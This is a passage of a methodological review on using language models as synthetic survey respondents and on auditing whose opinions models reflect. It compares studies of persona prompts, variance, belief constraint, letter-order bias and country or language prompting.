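Political scientists usually want to know who holds an opinion, and they often use regression to find out. A regression coefficient is the difference in score that goes with one trait when the other traits are the same, for example the difference in warmth towards Muslims between graduates and non-graduates of the same age, party and so on. Bisbee and colleagues put the human and synthetic scores into one equation:

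score = α + γI + βx + λ(I × x) + error

Here x stands for a person's traits, and I is 1 for ChatGPT's answers and 0 for people's. β is the human coefficient for a trait, and λ is how far ChatGPT's coefficient differs from it. The researchers ran 22 regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each of the two years.

The human and synthetic coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all the coefficients, they also had opposite signs. With thousands of respondents, even small differences become significant, so the 48% does not show how large the errors were. The reversed signs are harder to dismiss, because a researcher using the synthetic data would report that a trait goes with warmer feelings when it goes with colder ones in the human data.

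Coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party mostly had the right sign but tended to be too large. The coefficients for age, education, income and the other non-political traits were much less accurate, and researchers often have no good guess in advance about the effects of these traits.

### The same prompt three months later

Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of their prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, between the last two runs, without changing its name.

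They compared the runs by fitting a line that predicts each later score from the April score. If the model had not changed and its answers contained no randomness, the slope would be 1. The slope for June was 0.93, which is about what fresh random draws from the April answers would give. For July, the line was

July score = 19 + 0.75 × April score

On average, a score of 0 (the coldest) in April became 19 in July, and a score of 100 (the warmest) became 94. The researchers could not tell why. OpenAI might have trained the model further on human feedback to stop it expressing very cold feelings, or added new training text.

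OpenAI had promised access to the earlier version only until September 2023, so nobody can now repeat the original analysis on the same model. Open models avoid this problem because researchers can keep copies, but in 2023 running them required expensive hardware and more programming skill.

### Why the GPT-3 study reached a different verdict

Argyle and colleagues found "a striking degree of algorithmic fidelity" in GPT-3. Bisbee and colleagues, using the same American survey, warned researchers not to assume that synthetic answers would match human ones. The two studies differed in almost every other choice of method.

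| | GPT-3 study | ChatGPT study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| Persona prompt | First-person backstory or interview transcript | Second-person instruction |
| How the answer was read | Token probabilities for votes, written replies in the interviews | Written scores in a table |
| Outcome | Vote for one of two candidates, plus eleven interview variables | Warmth towards 11 groups, from 0 to 100 |
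| Main tests | Agreement, tetrachoric correlation, average difference in Cramér's V | Averages, standard deviations, regression coefficients |

The outcome being predicted probably mattered a great deal. Party nearly determines how most Americans vote, but it predicts much less well how warmly someone feels towards Jews or Asian Americans, and two people from the same party can differ by 40 points in their ratings.

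Bisbee and colleagues also used a stricter test. Unlike Cramér's V, a regression coefficient has a sign and separates each trait from the others. Given the size of GPT-3's errors in V, their test might well have found many significant differences in GPT-3's answers too.

The wording of the prompt explains part of the exaggerated hostility. People overstate polarisation when they estimate what others think, and a prompt that begins "You are" may similarly lead a model to estimate someone else's views. When Bisbee and colleagues changed the opening to "I am", the model's portrayal of the parties was less exaggerated, although the average error grew.

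How the researchers read the answers is less likely to matter, because 30 written answers at a temperature of 1 approximate the model's token probabilities fairly well.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. Both models came fairly close on overall results, and both did best where party and ideology predict the answer. GPT-3 performed close to chance for pure independents, and ChatGPT reproduced the effects of non-political traits poorly. Argyle and colleagues had set no threshold for success, so one team could judge such results a success for exploratory work and the other a failure for statistical inference.

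### How much human-feedback training explains

The remaining difference is the type of model, which Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) studied directly in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the GPT-3 study. The team used six open models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Each came in a base version and a version the team calls aligned, which its developer had trained further to be helpful, honest and harmless.

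Their first experiment gave the model short personas with a stated opinion, such as a gay person who dislikes straight people, and asked what that person would say about the group. The personas covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and party, with favourite colour as a harmless comparison. GPT-4o classified the 5,400 replies, and in a check of 450 it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another.

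Given the same prompt, base models added moral commentary to about 1% of their replies and aligned models to about 40%. Two-thirds of the aligned models' replies contained remarks in the voice of an AI assistant, compared with fewer than 1% of the base models'. An instruction to complete the sentence without editorialising or answering as an assistant lowered the aligned models' share to just under a quarter.

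A third of the personas disliked the group in question, and about a third of the base models' replies were negative, compared with only about 9% of the aligned models' replies, even when the aligned models were instructed not to editorialise. The base models' replies matched the persona's stated opinion nearly 80% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than the aligned models' replies. Most of this gap came from personas who disliked the group. When Lyman and colleagues asked the same personas about cargo shorts, the gap largely disappeared and the aligned models did slightly better.

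In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the GPT-3 study's test with four-word lists about each party, using the traits of 1,322 real respondents. They compared ten of the twelve models with the human lists, excluding the smaller pair of Google models because it rarely produced four words. Aligned models' lists were more positive, less negative and less extreme than those of base models, and they mentioned social groups at closer to the human rate. However, they overcorrected the base models' negativity and were too positive compared with the human lists. Real respondents used more negative words about Republicans than about Democrats. Base models reproduced this difference, but it mostly disappeared in aligned models.

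These results could explain some of what Bisbee and colleagues saw. If further training suppresses unkind opinions about social groups, few scores will fall at the cold end of the thermometer and the scores will vary too little, as happened for racial and religious groups. Such suppression would also fit the warmer scores after the June update.

This explanation fits the exaggerated partisan hostility less well, because the aligned models in the word-list experiment were milder about the parties than people were. Further training may exaggerate hostility by making a model follow its persona more closely. In the first experiment, party was the one subject on which aligned models expressed opinions about as readily and consistently as base models. In the second, a synthetic respondent's party was much easier to guess from an aligned model's words. A model that expresses party opinions freely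 and bases them mainly on the party label could exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans.

Lyman and colleagues did not use thermometers or regressions, so it is unknown how many of the wrong coefficients come from human-feedback training. The word-list comparison also can't separate the effect of training from that of prompt wording, because the base models received first-person prompts and the aligned models received second-person ones. Lyman and colleagues concluded that neither type of model is better in general and that researchers should test several models on their specific task.

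### Which traits the persona includes

Accuracy also depends on which traits the persona includes. Bisbee and colleagues collected their data again with two shorter personas, one with only demographic traits and the other with only political ones. They measured the average gap between each person's score and the mean score of that person's synthetic copies. The political persona was about as accurate as the full one, so adding age, gender, race, education, income and marital status barely improved accuracy.

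With the demographic persona alone, the errors grew much larger for the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but barely changed for the other racial and religious groups. For those other groups, neither kind of trait brought the model's answers much closer to those of individual people.

Lee and colleagues (2024) used synthetic respondents to predict attitudes to global warming and found that accuracy depended on which traits they supplied. Lyman and colleagues count these results among the more promising in the field, with some caveats. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a case study of votes in 2024 by Sen and colleagues (2026), in which adding attitudes such as party and ideology improved predictions more consistently than any other choice. As with votes in the GPT-3 study, though, the model can add little when the supplied traits are so closely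 related to the question.

### Typical answers in place of individual ones

*Answering the persona, not the person*, from November 2026, examines how models use the traits they are given. The researchers drew 14,000 respondents from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each respondent's persona had 31 traits, all taken from that person's survey answers: country, nine facts about the person's life, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following traditions or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each person, one question at a time.

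The researchers used regression to split the variance of the answers into the part the 31 traits predict and the part they do not. The table gives both parts as multiples of the total human variance, averaged over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by the traits | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
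| Correlation with the matched person's answers | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of dimensions, out of 15 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Gemini has 87% of the human variance, but a researcher who checked only this total could miss that the variation comes from a different source. Most of the variation among people is between individuals with similar traits, while most of the models' variation is between one set of traits and another. Bisbee and colleagues found the same pattern in ChatGPT, with too much difference between groups and too little within them.

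On some questions, the models' answers varied more than people's. When the models rated obedience as a value for children, the variance that the traits predicted was 1.22 times the entire human variance for both models. The persona included a rating of "doing what is told and following rules", and GPT-5-mini's answers followed it closely. The models' answers generally depended heavily on any trait whose wording resembled the question. People's answers depended more on their country, which accounted for 32% of the predictable variance for people, 14% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-5-mini.

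The models could also give the same answer for nearly every respondent. On interest in politics, "quite interested" made up 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's, but 33% of people's. One person in five answered "not at all interested", which the models chose about one time in a thousand.

The models were worse at predicting individuals' answers than a simple regression that used the same 31 traits. The regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's real answers. Unlike the models, the regression had learned from other people's answers, but the comparison shows that the traits contained more information than the models used correctly.

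Random error in human answers makes people look less predictable than they are. The researchers calculated that for this to explain the whole gap with GPT-5-mini, error would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variation in human answers to a typical question, far more than survey researchers normally assume.

Running the model several times doesn't restore the missing variety either. When GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 personas, the variance between runs was only 12% of the variance among people that the traits don't explain. A higher temperature would increase it, as Bisbee and colleagues found with ChatGPT, but random variation around a typical answer is not the same as stable differences of opinion between people.

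The design may have strengthened the effect. The 21 values always came directly before the question, and the answer options never changed order. The researchers did not test other arrangements.

### Opinions that fit together too well

The last row of the table concerns the links between answers to different questions. The researchers measured these with the participation ratio, which they calculated from the correlations among the 15 answers:

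participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The eigenvalues λ give the variance along each independent direction in the answers. The ratio would be 15 if all 15 answers were unrelated, and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It was nearly 10 for people and about 5 for the models. Knowing a few answers therefore makes it easier to guess the rest for a synthetic respondent than for a real person.

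Political scientists use the word constraint for this tendency of opinions to go together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured it in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They calculated polychoric correlations, which extend the tetrachoric correlation to questions with several ordered answers, and then measured how much of the total variance a single underlying dimension could explain. For k questions that all have the same positive correlation r with one another, that share is

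(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of 12%, and a correlation of 0.3 gives 31%. Modest increases in the correlations can therefore make a population look much more as if people differed only along a single scale.

Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint in the synthetic respondents than in people. A second measure, based on how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, also showed more constraint in the models. When they controlled for demographic traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people, so much of the models' extra constraint came from the personas' traits. The models also put too much weight on the main dimension of disagreement and missed smaller ones, which would hide people with mixed views, such as someone who is liberal on abortion and conservative on crime.

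These results strengthen the doubts about the GPT-3 interview study, whose prompts already contained a real person's answers. In the studies by Barrie and Cerina and in *Answering the persona, not the person*, the models worked from a description of the person, and the pattern of opinions they produced was too simple.

### Comparing whole respondents

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this. They used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 ANES, and treated each respondent's full set of answers as one point. Six models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, generated 100 respondents for each of several hundred demographic groups.

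The researchers measured the distance between each real person's answers and those of the most similar synthetic respondent. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the score reflects the people the model matches worst. They then divided it by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the most similar other real person. They call the result the respondent coverage gap. A score of 1 means that the synthetic sample is as good as a second sample of real people.

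| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with human averages and correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after correction of each question's distribution | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The language models did worse than independent draws, in which a respondent's answers to different questions are related only through the respondent's demographic group. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the evaluation. These methods cannot be built without survey data, but they are useful as reference points for judging the scores.

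Once the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the human proportions on each question, the models did better than drawing each answer independently. So the models contain some information about which opinions go together, and part of their failure came from getting the proportions on single questions wrong. They still did worse than the statistical model that used only averages and the correlations between pairs of questions.

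The models failed in different ways, not only by giving excessively coherent answers. Llama 3.3, for example, stayed close to common types of respondent and left out unusual ones. On the ANES, Qwen 3.5 and two OpenAI models also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

Generating more synthetic respondents improved the results slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 real ones, three models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried other temperatures, more reasoning, larger models and prompts that included all of a respondent's earlier answers. Some of these changes helped, and a few let a model match or slightly outperform independent draws, but none made it as good as the statistical model with correlations.

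They also showed that a high correlation score can mean very little. One published measure compares how average answers to different questions vary together across demographic groups. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. The measure ignores how each person's answers are related, so shuffling each question's answers among the members of a group leaves the score unchanged.

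### A test with psychological scales

Psychologists usually combine several questions into a scale and check that the questions measure the same thing, that different scales measure different things, and that the scales predict one another as expected from theory. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied these checks to 37 models in August 2026. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about change at their workplace, their engagement and their performance. For the main comparison, each model answered in Lithuanian as each of 100 of these employees in turn, based on 11 facts about the person and their job.

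The researchers combined five comparisons into a score from 0 to 1: answer distributions, correlations, the reliability of one scale, one indirect effect and demographic differences. The real answers of the 100 employees, compared with the full human sample, scored 0.89. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A statistical model that had learned averages and correlations from the other 163 employees scored 0.82. Which of these two models scores higher depends on how the comparisons are weighted, and MiniMax M3 scored clearly higher when the indirect effect and demographic differences counted for more.

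A simple classifier could nevertheless tell each model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, partly because the models avoided the ends of the scale. Within a single questionnaire, a real employee's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a synthetic respondent's. The models' answers also distinguished less clearly between related concepts. By a standard test, two-thirds of the pairs of related subscales were too similar to count as separate in the models' answers, compared with a third in people's answers.

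Unlike ChatGPT, which exaggerated the differences between the political parties, these models did not exaggerate group differences on average. Changing a persona from a non-managerial to a managerial job, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 in the human data. Changing the persona's gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no significant gender difference. Party labels may be a special case, because so much political writing describes the two sides as opposites.

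The most practical test was whether an analysis of synthetic data would hold for real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė built an equation from each model's answers to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. An equation built from other employees' answers explained 28% of the variance, and four models' equations did as well or slightly better. The average across all 37 models was −14%, where a negative value means the equation predicted less accurately than assigning everyone the average performance. MiniMax M3, which had the best overall score, was at −24%.

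The researchers also looked at indirect effects, in which one thing influences another through a third. In the original human study, a positive attitude to change went with more engagement, which went with better performance. Of the 37 models, 36 reproduced the direction of this effect, but they usually made it too strong, with a median of 0.42 compared with 0.16 among people. The researchers then checked seven other paths that had no significant indirect effect in the human data, and four were significant in the models' combined answers. The human sample is small and could have missed weak effects, but a researcher looking for new hypotheses in the synthetic data would have found four that the real employees' answers do not support.

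## Opinion audits: what models answer when given no persona

In an opinion audit, researchers usually give the model only the question, without the instructions on whom to imitate that a matched-sample study includes. They then work out whose answers the model's answers most resemble. They want to measure the model's default behaviour, which is what users get when they ask for an opinion without saying whose.

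### Pew's questions and 60 American groups

Santurkar and colleagues developed the method that became standard. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, privacy, race, family life and driverless cars. For each question, they calculated the weighted distribution of answers among all respondents and within 60 groups, each defined by a single trait such as age, religion, income or party.

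The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four base and five instruction-tuned, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer option. The option letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, so for some models much of it went to text that was not an answer. The researchers compared each model's answers with those of the public and of each group, using the alignment score (1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance).

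None of the models matched the American public closely. The researchers also scored each of the 60 groups against the public, and even the least typical group came closer than any model. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. That comparison is a little uneven, because it compares a model's average over all subjects with the parties' gap on one of the most divisive subjects.

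### Which groups the models resembled

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's further-trained models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. The table gives alignment scores for two base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, the newest OpenAI model in the study. The last column comes from a check in which the researchers shuffled the answer options.

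| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.674 |
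| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.703 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.673 |

The shift is consistent but small. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.06 higher with liberals than with the very conservative, but even its score with liberals was lower than ada's with any group in the table.

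Santurkar and colleagues pointed to the makeup of the workers who rated models' answers as a possible cause. OpenAI had described the raters for an earlier model as mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The researchers did not claim to have shown a link, because OpenAI has not published the equivalent data for its commercial models. AI21's further-trained model still resembled the base models, so this kind of training does not always move a model towards liberal and educated groups.

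The group a model was closest to also changed with the subject. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. The researchers divided the questions into 23 topics and counted how often the closest group on a topic was also the closest group overall. On average, this happened 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

### Almost all the probability on one answer

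Text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, it assigned more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden, a higher share than among Democrats, let alone all Americans. To see whether the model was picking unpopular answers or only exaggerating popular ones, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions until nearly all the weight fell on each group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It often gave the most common answer in those groups but assigned almost no probability to the answers of members who disagreed.

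A low alignment score can mean that a model is too certain, not that it favours the wrong side, which affects how to read the finding that further training made OpenAI's models less representative. If 60% of the public answers yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that puts a probability of 0.99 on yes has an alignment score of 0.61. A model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.90, even though only the first model identifies the majority view.

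### Telling the model which group to answer as

In a second test, Santurkar and colleagues measured steerability by telling the models to answer as one of 22 groups. They used 500 questions on which these groups often disagree. Each model saw the group's identity in three forms (an earlier answer, a short biography and an instruction to pretend). The steerability score for group G keeps whichever form worked best on each question:

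steerability(G) = average over questions of the highest of the three alignment scores with G

All the models except ada moved somewhat closer to the groups they were imitating. Most improved by about the same amount for every group, so models that had matched some groups better than others still did. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gaps, with scores of 0.824 for liberals and 0.798 for conservatives.

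Keeping the best prompt for each question inflates the models' scores. If one prompt scores 0.9 and 0.7 on two questions and another scores 0.7 and 0.9, both average 0.8, but the steerability score is 0.9. A researcher who wanted to use the model in place of a survey could not choose prompts this way, because choosing requires the human answers. Gaps between groups remained even under this generous rule, which makes the negative result more convincing.

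Some of the improvement may also have been unrelated to the groups. In a separate check on the 500 questions, the researchers added an instruction to read the question carefully and select one option. The instruction did not mention age or any other trait, but it raised davinci's alignment with people aged 18 to 29 from 0.796 to 0.837.

### An audit across countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the United States. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey into a 2,556-question dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. They tested one model, an Anthropic chat model trained mostly on English text, then on ratings from people in North America and on a list of written principles. Some of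 these principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

They measured the similarity between the model's answers P and a country's answers Q with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, M:

similarity(P, Q) = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

Like the KL divergence, this measure ignores the order of the options.

With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues thought this was likely due to the English training text and the North American human-feedback ratings. To their surprise, the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on which countries' answers the model's were closest to. This suggests that the ratings may have mattered less than the text.

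Like text-davinci-003, this model was sometimes far more certain than any population. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

### Answering as a Russian and answering in Russian

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model "How would someone from Russia answer the following question", and did the same for five other countries. Overall, the model's answers became most similar to those of people in the country named in the prompt, but some individual answers look like stereotypes.

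One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. In both the United States and Russia, about 31% of respondents called it unacceptable. With no country in the prompt, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and rated "depends on the situation" more likely. Asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had said "acceptable". Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

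The wording of the prompt only partly excuses the model's answers, because the model almost ruled out "acceptable", the most common answer among Russians. The prompt asks about "someone" from Russia, so a model might reasonably reply with the most common answer instead of describing the whole range.

Naming a country in the prompt could also move the model's answers away from the opinions of people there. Most people in Turkey agreed that people are better off in a free market even though some are rich and some are poor. The model mostly agreed when the prompt named no country, but mostly disagreed when asked to answer for someone from Turkey.

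In the last experiment, the researchers asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers rated 100 of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Changing the language did not make the model's answers resemble those of the people who speak it. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

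One question was whether people should be free to make public statements that call for violent protest. In Turkey, 57% said the government should be able to prevent such statements. The model gave the same answer when asked in English how a Turk would reply, but when asked in Turkish it defended free speech.

### A preference for the letter A

Both audits assume that a model's answer probabilities are a response to the question's meaning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this assumption on 43 models ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about topics such as age, education, work and health insurance. The survey has answers from about 3.2 million people, which makes it an unusually precise human benchmark.

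The first warning sign was that base models spread their answers about equally widely on every question. Americans divide almost evenly by sex, but most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers to these two questions had similar entropy. Larger models spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, but they did so on every question.

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the option letters. To check, they asked each question with the options in many different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as

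A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. Every answer spends the same amount of time next to the letter A, so a model that responds only to the meaning of the options will have an A-bias of 0.

Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.90 on option A regardless of what A stands for. With two options, its A-bias is 0.40. If the question is about sex and A means male, the model seems to represent a population that is 90% male, or 90% female if the options are swapped.

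All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labelled A, probably because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, small models favoured the answer labelled I.

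### What remained after shuffling

To remove the effect of answer order, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over the different orders. In the invented example, the average of 90% male and 10% male is 50%. Base models' averaged answers were similarly even, with normalised entropy close to 1 on every question, which means the models had almost no preference for particular answers once their preference for certain letters and positions had cancelled out.

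Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still usually spread more evenly across the options than people's. The researchers measured whether each model was closer to the census or to a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. On average, every model was closer to the uniform guess. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was nearer to the census than to the uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

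They also had models complete whole questionnaires, with each answer sampled from the model's probabilities and added to the prompt for the next question. For every model, a classifier could tell these synthetic respondents from real ones with more than 90% accuracy, and with at least 99% accuracy on the ANES questionnaire from the GPT-3 interview study. Filling in one missing answer, as GPT-3 did in that study, is much easier than producing a realistic set of answers without any real answers to start from.

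### Why random answers resemble some groups more than others

A model that answers at random should not represent anyone in particular. But the alignment score will still rank groups, and the ranking can look meaningful. Take a yes-or-no question to which a share g of some group answers yes. If the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the Wasserstein distance between them is |g − 0.5|, so

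alignment = 1 − |g − 0.5|

The score depends only on how evenly the group is divided, not on which side the majority takes. The table shows the score for three invented groups on two questions.

| Group | Yes to question 1 (%) | Yes to question 2 (%) | Alignment with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 90 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Moderates | 55 | 45 | 0.95 |
| Liberals | 10 | 90 | 0.60 |

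The model has no opinions, and moderates get the highest score in the last column because they disagree among themselves. An auditor who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that the model holds moderate opinions, perhaps learned from training text written mostly by moderates. The same applies to any model whose answers are nearly uniform.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data. For every model they examined, the subgroups with the most even answers appeared to be the best represented. They then repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys from both audits. The models' answers were again closer to uniform guesses than to the answers of any American group or country, and their alignment with a group again rose with the entropy of that group's answers.

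Many of the first audit's results can now be read differently. Pew's surveys show how close each group's answers are to uniform compared with other groups in the same demographic category. The closest are those of people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups that the base models seemed to represent best. The furthest are those of people over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had singled out as poorly represented.

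Two other results from that audit fit the same explanation. Ada, the smallest base model (350 million parameters), scored higher overall than davinci (175 billion). This is unsurprising if the score rewards even answers, but would be odd if it measured knowledge of public opinion. The base models also gave the "refused" option between 13% and 21% of the probability, whereas people refused 1.5% of the time. A model choosing at random between five letters, one of which means "refused", would refuse 20% of the time.

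### How much of the two audits survives

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion surveys as in the census test. The opinion results are not open to an objection that applies to the census test, which asks for facts about a person. A model with no persona has no sex, income or health insurance to report, so spreading its probability evenly might be the most sensible thing it can do.

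A second limit is that the models had no persona, so the results are of little use for judging silicon samples, where personas change a model's answers.

The criticism is weakest for large instruction-tuned models. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning moved the answers closer to the census. On Pew's questions, three large instruction-tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, were exceptions to the link between alignment and entropy when the options were in their original order. The researchers also left OpenAI's models out of the opinion-survey tests because of the cost, so they did not retest text-davinci-003, which had shown the clearest liberal tilt.

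Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested that this tilt could also come from letter and order biases, but the shuffled results from the original audit count against that. With the options in random order, text-davinci-003 still scored 0.708 with liberals, 0.687 with moderates and 0.661 with conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues used only one random order per question, but over 1,498 questions a preference for the letter A should favour liberal and conservative answers about equally often.

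Text-davinci-003's answer distribution was also far from uniform. When a model puts all its probability on one of two answers, its alignment with a group is the share of the group that gives the same answer, so a higher score with liberals means that more liberals agree with it. The tilt towards liberal and educated groups after human-feedback training therefore seems real, though small. The base models' apparent closeness to moderates and people on low incomes probably has more to do with those groups than with the models.

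The country results are harder to judge. Anthropic's model was very certain on some questions, so it was not always answering uniformly, and Durmus and colleagues reported that their main conclusions held when they shuffled the options. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test that model, and the original audit does not show how closely a uniform guess would have matched each country's answers. Some of the differences between countries could come from how evenly their people are divided.

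### Countries and languages in newer models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the country audit with eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey and data from 66 countries. They had each model write a percentage for every option instead of reading its answer probabilities. This method works with any chatbot and is much less sensitive to the order of the options. For every model, the countries' scores before and after shuffling the options correlated at 0.96 or higher. The method also changes the task from answering a question to describing how answers are distributed, and when the prompt names no country, it is unclear whose answers the model is describing.

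The broad pattern was the same as in 2023. DeepSeek-R1 had an alignment score of 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Although the model was developed in China, its score with China was only 0.817.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the countries and scored this world average against each country. The world average was even closer to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1 was. The model scored high with those countries mostly because their opinions are typical, just as a random answerer scores high with moderates because moderates are divided. Compared with the world average, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States, closer to some other developed countries, and further from most of the rest.

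They also found that asking in the local language usually improves the match, unlike in the 2023 audit. They tested eight languages in ten countries against three kinds of English prompt, and the local language did better in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The table gives the alignment scores with China.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 0.835 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
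| Chinese, no country | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.837 |
| English, told to answer as someone from China | 0.895 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Chinese, told to answer as someone from China | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.859 |
| English, also shown five real Chinese response distributions | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.860 |
| Chinese, also shown five real Chinese response distributions | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.877 |

Naming the country in the prompt helped GPT-5 more than changing the language did. Once the prompt named China, the language made almost no difference. For Germany, when the prompt didn't name a country, GPT-5 did slightly worse in German than in English.

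The disagreement with Durmus and colleagues has several possible causes. The newer models have probably learned more from text in other languages, and Liu and colleagues used the World Values Survey's official translations and a different way of reading the answers. The two teams also emphasised different tests. Liu and colleagues counted any improvement, while Durmus and colleagues stressed that answers given in Russian remained closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion, which could be true even if the answers had moved some way towards Russian opinion.

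The country prompt is still a standard design. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies it to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 countries.

### Who the model thinks is asking

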